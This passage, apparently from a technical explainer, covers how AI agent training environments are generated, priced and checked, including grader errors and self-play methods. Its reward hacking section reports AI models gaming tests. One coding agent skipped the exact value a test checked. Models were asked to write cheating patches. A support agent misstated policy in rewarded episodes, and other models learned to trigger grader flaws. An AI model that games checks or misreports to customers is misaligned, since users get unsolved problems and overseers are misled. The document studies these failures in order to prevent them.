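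The large AI companies reveal less about their methods. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek used a pipeline to create thousands of environments for its V3.2 model, but released neither the pipeline nor the environments.

### Starting from an agent's mistakes

A developer can also use the agent's failures to decide what to build next, as in the active generation of prompts. Dong and colleagues set aside five environments from each of 20 categories and generate new tasks for them in every round. After the agent has tried these tasks, a second model reads the records of the agent's failures, ranks the environments where the agent did worst, and writes guidelines for new training tasks. The program generates these tasks, adding to the databases where necessary, and training continues.

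Two rounds of the procedure raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 52.4 to 55.8 on BFCL v4, and from 29.5 to 38.1 on the database section of MCP-Mark, another test with real tool servers. An EnvScaler model also improved, from 47.6 to 50.0 on BFCL v4 and from 9.5 to 15.1 on the MCP-Mark section. Most of the gain came in the first round. Each round also added training, and Dong and colleagues do not compare the results with the same amount of training on untargeted tasks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the diagnosis.

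In the shop example, this method would detect that an agent often refunds the wrong card and generate more orders paid for with two cards. It would not reveal that customers throw boxes away, because an agent can fail only at tasks it has been given.

### Choosing a different change for each seed

These systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell from their scores how much any single design choice matters. Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which they built and checked environments the same way each time and varied only how the generator changed each seed.

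A seed here is a complete task for an agent that works through the command line, consisting of an instruction, data files, a reference solution, tests, and the software environment. The generator has to rewrite these parts together, since nobody could pass a task that combined a new instruction with the old tests. A new environment counts as verified only if its reference solution passes its tests.

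Envs-FORGE first has the model in training attempt each of 100 seeds, which gives a pass rate $\hat{p}$. It then considers six possible changes. The generator can make the task harder, make it easier, or vary it at the same difficulty. Each of these can stay within the same skills ("in depth") or move to neighbouring ones ("in breadth"). The predicted pass rate after a change is

$$\tilde{p} = \hat{p} + \Delta\gamma$$

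limited to between 0 and 1. $\Delta$ is −0.25 for a harder task, +0.25 for an easier one and 0 for a variation, while $\gamma$ is 1 in depth and 0.65 in breadth. The program scores each change by how close the prediction comes to 50%:

$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p} - 0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

An optimisation program chooses among the six, though with one choice per seed this mostly amounts to taking the highest score. Four of the published cases show how it works:

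| Seed task | Pass rate | Change | Predicted pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a script that processes log files | 0.75 | Harder | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Merge customer data from three files | 1.00 | Harder | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Install a service and monitor its logs | 0.00 | Easier | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Repair the record of a chess game | 0.53 | Varied | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The figures of 0.25 are assumptions, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that every finished task moves by that much. A task that the model always or never solves can't score above 0.46, and the total for all 100 seeds was 49.9, or about 0.5 each. The model therefore probably solved most of the seeds either almost always or almost never. The decision for those seeds is simple, because the impossible tasks need to be easier and the trivial ones harder.

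Wu and colleagues compared this with three fixed recipes. Few-shot prompting is meant to produce a close variant of the seed, Self-Instruct a related task in the same field, and Evol-Instruct a deeper or broader version. They ran each method until it had produced 100 verified environments, then trained Qwen 3.5 35B on those 100. They tested the trained model on two sets of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench Core and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real code repositories.

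| Training environments | Terminal-Bench Core | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Envs-FORGE beat the best fixed recipe on all three, by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Without error bars, margins this small are not very convincing individually, though it helps that Envs-FORGE led every time. The gain over the untrained model is clearer, at 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench Core for this model and 6.8 to 8.1 points for three smaller ones.

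The experiment doesn't show why the method works. Envs-FORGE is the only one of the four methods that can make a task easier, and that option alone might account for its lead. A version that picked among the six changes at random would help test this, but Wu and colleagues leave such tests for later. Envs-FORGE also took more attempts to reach 100 environments, 291 compared with 190 to 226 for the others, and it needs trial runs to estimate the pass rates.

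The experiment also does not measure the value of the seeds, because it had no condition without them. It does show that the way a generator uses a seed matters. With the same number of environments, few-shot prompting gained 3.2 points on Terminal-Bench Core and Envs-FORGE gained 9.2.

Making a task easier can also make it less realistic. The seed about installing a service involved a running application, the system's log service and the rotation of old files. The easier version replaces all this with a fixed set of log entries to analyse. The agent still practises finding repeated restarts and recent errors, but not installing or running anything. The shop example could be simplified in the same way, by replacing a confused customer with a neat summary of the complaint. The agent might well learn the refund rules faster, but it would need to practise with the confused customer again before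 training ended.

### What environments cost

Generated environments look extraordinarily cheap beside the prices that people in the industry quoted to Barber and Denain in early 2026:

| What the price covers | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| An AWM environment with ten tasks | Under $1 |
| An AutoEnv environment | $4 |
| One human-built task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
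| A copy of a website | $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a product like Slack | $300,000 |

These prices cover different things. An AutoEnv environment is a text game with fewer than 500 lines of code, and the $4.12 covers only the use of the model. If that is an average over all 100 themes, each of the 65 working environments cost about $6.30, not including the reviewers' time or the researchers' work on the system. A price of $1,000 for a human-built task includes an expert's time, quality control and the vendor's profit. It may also include many rounds of changes to stop models from getting a high score by cheating. A copy of a website may support hundreds of tasks, so its price per task can be low. Exclusive deals cost four or five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

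The price of a task is also only part of what it costs to train on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company in this business, that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. Suppose a generated task costs $1 and a human-built one $1,000. With the computation, the totals are $2,401 and $3,400. If every human-built task is useful, the generated ones are cheaper only when more than 71% of them are useful too:

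$$\frac{2401}{3400} \approx 0.71$$

This calculation is rough, since a developer can drop a broken task after a few attempts, before spending the full $2,400, and training small models costs far less. But for a company training a leading model, the saving on the task itself matters much less than the table suggests.

People who buy environments complain about quality as well. One researcher told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to train on copies of websites, but that people all "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". (To vibe code is to let a model write software without checking it carefully.) AWM's results seem to contradict this, because its models improved even though most of its environments had bugs. Both may be right, because AWM trained small models that often failed at basic tool use, and an environment with a few bugs is good enough for practising that. Leading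 models have already learned basic tool use and need to practise the details, which a careless copy gets wrong.

The difference between human-built and generated tasks is also less clear than their prices suggest, since contractors may be using AI themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main obstacle to producing more tasks was managing experts and checking their work, rather than finding experts. Another interviewee said that good task writers know how people use the tools. Companies can learn this from their own users' data, and Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a code editor.

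The market for environments was growing quickly, and Barber and Denain saw particularly strong growth in environments for office work, such as expense reports and customer records. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Computation remained a far larger expense. OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on it for research and development in 2026.

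### From benchmarks to real work

The case for generated environments depends on transfer, meaning that what an agent learns in them also helps elsewhere. Better scores on benchmarks that played no part in training are evidence of this, but they can have other causes. Dong and colleagues retested the AWM models, and their results differ from the original ones:

| Test of the 8-billion-parameter model | Before AWM training | After AWM training |
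|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3, original test | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCL v4, retest | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| τ²-bench, original test | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, retest | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| MCP-Mark, retest | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The gain on τ²-bench held up in the retest, but the gain on BFCL disappeared. The fourth version of BFCL adds web searches and memory tasks, which AWM doesn't cover, but these additions don't fully explain the change. On one group of simpler questions, the model improved from 59.6 to 80.4 in the original test, but in the retest it scored 90.2 both before and after training.

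The most likely reason is the way the original test presented the tools. Wang and colleagues gave the models just two commands, one to list the available tools and one to call a tool by name, as the AWM environments do. An untrained model may have lost many points because it wasn't used to this format, which training would have taught it along with anything else it learned. This explanation fits the gains on BFCL, which were 26.7 points on the simplest questions and 1.1 on the hardest. Dong and colleagues have a competing system, so they aren't neutral, but their retest did confirm the result on τ²-bench.

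Agents can also carry harmful habits over from training. AWM has no tasks that an agent should refuse, and its training penalises an agent that doesn't use the tools. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. This would be a problem for the shop, where the agent should respond to some messages without using the refund tool.

Dong and colleagues report wider gains for their own system. Their 8-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate on the shop section of τ²-bench, from 34.0% to 72.8%, and also improved on coding and research benchmarks. However, before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on 40,000 worked examples from a stronger ByteDance model, so some of the improvement comes from imitating that model. Their main comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of reinforcement learning. Their results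 with different numbers of environments are a better sign that the environments help. The average score on four parts of the benchmarks kept rising as they added environments, from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all 1,978, and most of the increase came from the first 500.

None of these experiments tested agents on work for real customers or colleagues. The benchmarks simplify that work by giving each task a clear goal and a fixed scoring method. SWE-bench Verified comes closest to real work because it uses real repositories, but its problem statements are much more complete than most real requests.

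Robotics researchers call the difference between results in simulation and in the real world the **sim-to-real gap**. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that this gap explains why AI has changed programming and mathematics so much more than other professions. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor stays still. Hammering is much harder to simulate because a small error in the forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that fails with a real hammer. Code is predictable like the floor, since a program follows the same rules in training as in use. Mathematical proofs are similar because a computer can check them. But nearly all office work involves other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027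 or 2028.

Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, has described a more extreme version of this worry. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers in September 2026 to imagine that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Millidge answered that AI might become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment, while a persistent sim-to-real gap blocked everything else. He thinks this is unlikely, though, because reinforcement learning already produces some of the necessary generalisation in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with the scenario and added that whatever models are worst at, such as judgement or checking their own work, might keep holding back progress.

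Lee and Millidge could both be right about timing, since a gap that slows the spread of AI through office work for a few years could still close well before 2036. They differ on what to expect from more environments. If skills generalise as Millidge expects, a developer doesn't need an accurate copy of every workplace, and a large and varied set of rough ones might be enough. If Lee is right, much of the remaining difficulty lies in the people, and adding more databases would not reduce it.

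The shop's refund tool does the same thing every time, so a generator can copy it well once somebody has supplied the refund policy. Customers are less predictable, which makes them harder to copy. AWM leaves them out. It gives the agent each task as one complete instruction, and no simulated customer replies.

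## Checking answers, graders and difficulty

A generated task can be broken in several ways, and it makes sense to look first for the faults that are easiest to detect. Developers can start by checking whether the task runs and whether anyone could solve it. Then they check the answers, try to cheat the grader, and measure how often the model in training succeeds.

### Running the task and solving it

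A program can check almost by itself whether a task runs. It starts the environment, calls each tool and looks for errors, much as AWM's pipeline does.

It is harder to establish whether an agent can solve the task. If the task comes with a reference solution, a program can run that solution through the grader, as Envs-FORGE does. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) sampled 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had to drop one because its reference fix failed in the test setup. Without a reference solution, a single success by any model is good evidence that the task can be solved, provided the model didn't cheat.

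If every attempt fails, a program can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. Developers then need a blind solve, in which a person who hasn't seen the answer attempts the task. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero is suspect unless someone has solved it blind. In the shop example, an employee would get the kettle message and the agent's tools and try to issue the refund. If the generator hadn't created an order for the kettle, the employee would soon notice.

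People find many faults this way, even in well-known benchmarks. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. This took 404 engineer-hours, or about 33 minutes for each task in the set. At that rate, checking the roughly 10,000 tasks in AWM's environments would take about 5,500 hours. A developer working at this scale can practically have people check only a sample, or the tasks that programs have flagged.

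### Filtering the answers

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 answers and 600 are right. A checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 570 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so about 93% of the accepted pool is right. It also rejects 30 right answers.

In general, if a share $a$ of the answers is right, and the checker accepts a share $\phi$ of the right answers and $\psi$ of the wrong ones, then the share of the accepted pool that is right is

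$$\frac{a\phi}{a\phi + (1-a)\psi}$$

On harder tasks the generator gets fewer answers right, so a much larger share of the answers the same checker accepts are wrong. The last column of the table uses error rates from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. In one of those studies, a language model checking competition maths answers accepted 83.8% of the right ones and 33.6% of the wrong ones.

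| Right before filtering | Right after filtering (95% and 10%) | Right after filtering (83.8% and 33.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 79% |
| 20% | 70% | 38% |
| 5% | 33% | 12% |
| 2% | 16% | 5% |

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the checker is wrong equally often on hard and easy tasks. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers without a reference answer. The checkers recognised right answers less often as problems got harder, partly because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a right answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's checkers rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A filter that rejects more of the right answers to hard problems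 leaves a dataset that is easier as well as smaller.

A better generator also makes mistakes that are harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong ones build a coherent argument on an early error. Suppose 60% of the generated answers are right and a checker accepts 95% of those. If it catches 68% of the wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it catches only 17%, 63% are right, barely above the initial 60%. These models are old now, but the problem could recur whenever a developer uses a new generator with an older checker.

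A rule-based checker made different mistakes from the model in the table. On the same maths problems, it accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Rules often fail on notation, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In another study in the review, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were the reference answer written another way.

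People are useful mainly for measuring the checker's errors. In the first example, someone who read 200 randomly chosen accepted answers would expect to find about 13 wrong ones. To measure how often the checker rejects right answers, they would also need to read some of the rejected answers, about 8% of which are right. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, because its answers change as it learns.

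### Who writes the rubric

A simple program can't judge the quality of a reply, and a model that grades it may prefer answers that merely look good. Yu and colleagues, who also ran the comparison of seeded and seed-free queries, tested how much a rubric helps. They annotated 150 pairs of answers, in each of which the worse answer had a superficial advantage. In 50 pairs it was longer, in 50 it had better formatting, and in 50 it sounded more confident or professional. Nine models chose the better answer in each pair, with and without a rubric. The table gives the share of correct choices for two of them:

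| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no rubric | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rubric | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, rubric | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, so length and formatting misled it. All nine models improved with a rubric, by 0.18 to 0.39 on average. The pairs came from a benchmark built to be misleading, so judges would probably do better on ordinary answers.

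*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also compares human and model-written rubrics. For each of 1,147 instructions, two annotators independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no requirements without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. On the full benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it wrote itself and 84.9% with the human one. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, their own rubrics added only about 3 points, and the human rubrics added another 28 and 22 points, respectively. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly didn't close the gap.

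One of their examples closely resembles the kettle message. A user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks. A model-written rubric for the kettle message could likewise reward an agent for guessing which kettle the customer means. This would undo much of the benefit of a realistic seed, because the agent would learn to ignore the missing detail that made the message informative.

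Newer methods produce better rubrics. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. The model then writes deliberately bad answers whose faults the rubric might miss, and adds criteria to catch them. The program then removes any criterion that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one. Scores from these rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's scores did. Tkachenko and colleagues still call expert rubrics the gold standard, although writing them for a whole dataset can take hundreds of doctors or bankers. Their result favours automation even though they work for Handshake AI, which Barber and Denain list among the companies that sell human-labelled data.

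The shop might get most of the benefit from a small amount of expert time. With two human-written requirements per instruction, Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% when it used a complete rubric it wrote itself. The refund manager could write two requirements for each type of complaint and let a model add the rest.

### Reward hacking

**Reward hacking** is getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment.

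In the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, Rajan found a patch that passed its test without fixing the general problem. The model's developers had kept 5,016 attempts at coding tasks because the resulting code passed the tests. In this attempt, the agent had added a condition that skips `root[4]['b'][2]`, the exact location that the test checked. A model that trains on this attempt learns to write code that passes the test without solving the user's problem.

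To find out how common such patches are, Rajan ran 873 of the attempts alongside the reference fixes. In a situation described in the task, 19.4% of them behaved differently from the reference. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. That figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how two model reviews are combined, and no person checked the judgements.

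Developers can look for weak graders before training by asking a model to cheat. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and it succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks. The newer Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. Both models could see the tests and part of the reference fix, so they had more help than a model in training normally gets. Even so, newer models may be able to cheat graders that current models can't.

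Models are less reliable at repairing the graders. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block the cheats, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the reference fix, so they would have marked a correct solution wrong. A second model judged whether each new test blocked the cheat. A program could check 61 of its "yes" answers, and 30 of those were wrong. The solution is to run every new test on both the reference fix and the cheat, and keep it only if the fix passes and the cheat fails. This check is automatic and takes little compute, but it requires a trustworthy reference fix. For SWE-bench tasks, human programmers wrote that fix.

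An office task can have the same weakness. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support environment at Uber with a refund tool much like the shop's. When the grader checked only the outcome, the agent had misrepresented some constraint in about 40% of the episodes it was rewarded for. In the shop, an agent might issue the correct $38 refund while telling the customer something false about the returns policy. Uber's team added programs that compare the agent's claims with what the tools returned, and count records before and after to catch any the agent shouldn't have created. The paper gives little detail about how the team measured the 40%.

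### Which grading errors do damage

A grader can make many mistakes without ruining the training, as long as the model can't learn to cause them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors using $J = \phi - \psi$, where $\phi$ is the share of right answers the grader accepts and $\psi$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If $J$ is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. The checker in the first example has a $J$ of 0.85.

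Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of grading errors in training on short Python problems. Sometimes they reversed the test results for all the attempts at a problem, so that passes became failures and vice versa. With 20% of these groups reversed, Qwen3-8B finished within about one percentage point of its score with clean grading, and with 30% it lost about two points. A reversal changes the sign of every attempt's weight in training, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average weight is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At 20%, the average weight keeps the correct sign and 60% of its size. Reversing 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this result comes from only two runs.

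They also replaced the tests with models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to contradict this. They found that wrong reference answers made a model 8% to 10% worse at maths, and that earlier studies had reported no such harm because many of their supposedly wrong answers were right. But Zhu and Kang used a different kind of wrong answer, taken from the model's own mistakes, so the grader kept rewarding errors the model was already inclined to make. Generated training data could easily have this problem if the same model, or a closely related one, writes the reference answers.

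The most dangerous grading errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, the model's real success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader was correct. In another study, a model trained against a judge that tended to accept phrases that sound like reasoning eventually gave "Thought Process:" as 94% of its answers. A developer who looked only at the training scores would have thought both runs were going well.

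### Useful difficulty

A program can measure difficulty by letting the model try each task repeatedly. Since GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score, a hard task needs at least one success. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
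| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% | 98% |

This helps to explain why interviewees told Barber and Denain that tasks need a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With only eight attempts per task, a developer would see no success on 85% of tasks with a 2% pass rate, and might discard them as impossible. With 64 attempts, the developer would still see no success on about a quarter of them.

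Developers probably drop tasks above the upper threshold, around 70%, because harder tasks would make better use of the computation. Even at that pass rate, a task nearly always provides some signal, since all eight attempts succeed only 6% of the time. One interviewee recommended including some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, since these can become learnable as the model improves. A developer who does this has to measure the pass rates again during training.

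These measurements are only as accurate as the grader. If a task is impossible but the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, the task will appear to have a 10% pass rate, and the difficulty check will select it as useful. If the true pass rate is 2%, the same grader accepts about 12% of all attempts, and about 83% of those are wrong. GRPO also gives rare successes more weight: a single success in eight attempts gets about +2.6, while four successes get +1 each. Wrongly accepted answers therefore do the most damage on the hardest tasks, so it makes sense to have people check those tasks first.

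### Whether a checker adds information

A checker can help teach a model something new even though it only chooses among answers the generator has written. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed how in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, and counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true values. The model's standard answer was right 20.2% of the time. When it wrote 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it ranked as most probable was right only 19.2% of the time. The model often produced a right answer that it did not rank first, and a checker can supply the missing information about which candidate is right.

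They then trained new models on the first model's answers. The new model did worse than the first even with 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model had trained on. This is a simple case of model collapse, the loss of quality when models train on model output. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model also overtook the first with an imperfect checker, at a noise level that, by their formula, corresponds to accepting every right answer and about half of the wrong ones.

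Their theory covers a simpler problem with only two possible answers and unlimited data. The new model learns perfectly if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. Without a checker, $p_\star$ is 0.5. For the checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it is about 0.905, so the generator could be wrong nine times out of ten. According to the filtering formula, this is the point at which exactly half of the accepted pool is right. Real tasks don't switch so abruptly, partly because wrong answers usually differ from one another.

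A more capable model isn't necessarily a better checker. Feng and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on its own news summaries. Selecting the training summaries with Llama-3 worked no better than choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. Letting Llama-2 select its own did improve the model. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from, and it also gained from human-written news articles it hadn't trained on before. Some of the new information therefore came from those articles, not the selection.

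*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model is retrained many times on synthetic data filtered by a checker. In the paper's mathematical model, the checker has its own estimate of the truth and accepts only data that roughly agrees with it. Each round moves the trained model closer to that estimate. If the checker is slightly wrong, the trained model improves at first, because the filter removes random errors, but then levels off or gets worse as it takes on the checker's bias.

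In an experiment with handwritten digits, an image generator started with only 500 real images and trained for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% that a checker rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. But the best checker had been trained on those 60,000 images, which is why the generator needed so few. With checkers trained on fewer real images, the improvement stopped earlier or reversed.

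A common way for a model to grade itself during training is to treat the answer that most of its attempts agree on as correct and reward it. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the accuracy of these rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising. In one study, getting correct answers from an outside source for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

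The shop's refund manager could therefore check a random sample of graded refunds to estimate how often the grader is wrong, and separately check cases the grader is likely to get wrong, such as a refund that the agent issues on some attempts and refuses on others. The manager's corrections would probably be more useful on the second group.

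## Letting a model set its own tasks

The checks described so far measure a task's difficulty after a generator has written it and discard tasks that are too easy or too hard. A developer can instead train the generator to write tasks at the right level. In **self-play**, one model, or two copies of it, both sets and solves the tasks. AlphaZero mastered board games this way without studying human games. The rules of chess determine who has won, but training a language model on questions it writes itself requires some other way to check the answers.

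### The challenger and the solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one pretrained model. The challenger writes maths questions and the solver answers them. Each round has five steps:

1. The challenger writes a batch of questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. A program rewards the challenger for questions that split the solver's answers, and GRPO updates the challenger. The solver doesn't change during this stage.
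3. The updated challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver answers each of these ten times too. The most common answer becomes the reference answer, whether or not it is right.
4. The program keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the reference.
5. GRPO trains the solver on the remaining questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise.

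The challenger's reward for a question is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. At $\hat{p} = 0.5$ the reward is 1, the maximum. At 0.9 it is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The program then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups questions with similar wording, and each question loses the share of the batch that its group takes up. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies, each of them loses 0.25, which wipes out a reward of 0.2 completely.

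In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both roles. Its reward for setting a puzzle is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 minus the pass rate. The two rules compare as follows, before any penalties:

| Share of attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours puzzles that the model rarely solves, while R-Zero favours tasks on which the model's attempts split evenly, because these give GRPO the strongest training signal. The "share" in the Absolute Zero column is the share of attempts that are correct, but in the R-Zero column it is only the share that agree with one another.

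### What running code adds

Each Absolute Zero puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part missing. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. When writing a program, it sees only half of the examples, so it can't just list the answers. The system runs every proposed program in Python before turning it into a puzzle, and discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

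Running the program gives the model the right answer without it having to work it out, so the model can even set puzzles that are too hard for it to solve. For example, multiplying 61 by 53 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer, so the model can set a puzzle by giving a program that multiplies two numbers and asking which inputs produce 3,233. The Python check also accepts any input that produces the required output, even one the model didn't have in mind when it set the puzzle.

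A majority vote can't correct a mistake that the solver makes most of the time. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question on 40% of its attempts and the same wrong answer on the other 60%. With ten attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote 63% of the time, the right one wins 17% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time. R-Zero would therefore usually train the solver to repeat its mistake. In Absolute Zero, a code puzzle with the same odds would have a pass rate of 0.4, and the solver would get a reward only for the right answer.

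R-Zero's reward adds to the problem by sending the challenger towards questions on which the vote is close. An answer that only three of ten attempts gave can become the reference. VentureBeat reports that the voted answers were right 79% of the time in the first round, and less often as the questions became harder. The wrong ones are also the kind of error that Zhu and Kang found most harmful, because the model was already inclined to make them.

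Code execution also can't show that a puzzle was worth setting, only that the answer is right, and it needs a task that a program can express. Huang and colleagues chose maths because its answers are objective enough to vote on without running code. Neither voting nor code execution would work for the reply to the kettle message, because good and bad replies could each be worded in many ways. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role, but this brings back the problems with length and tone described earlier.

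### Gains without human questions

Absolute Zero worked better with larger models. It raised the average score of Qwen's coding models by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the puzzles were about code.

The headline result, which beat every rival trained on human-curated problems, started from a coding model. Zhao and colleagues also trained plain Qwen2.5-7B, which allows a closer comparison:

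| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Curated problems | Average on code and maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 48.6 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the average score from 16.0 to 19.2, and SimpleRL-Zoo raised it to 20.5. The model's own puzzles therefore helped roughly as much as several thousand curated problems, though the training recipes also differed. As a side effect, the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment".

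R-Zero raised the maths average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 49.2 to 54.7. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the first round produced 5.5 of the smaller model's 6.5-point gain and 4.2 of the larger model's 5.5. The page also reports that the larger model reached 51.9 when the solver practised on questions from an untrained challenger, so about half of that model's gain did not require training the challenger.

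### Why the gains stop

Huang and colleagues continued for a fourth round and also tried smaller models. The maths averages were:

| Rounds | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

The larger models peaked later, but all three declined. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model fell to 42.9, almost exactly where it had started, and the 8-billion-parameter model fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

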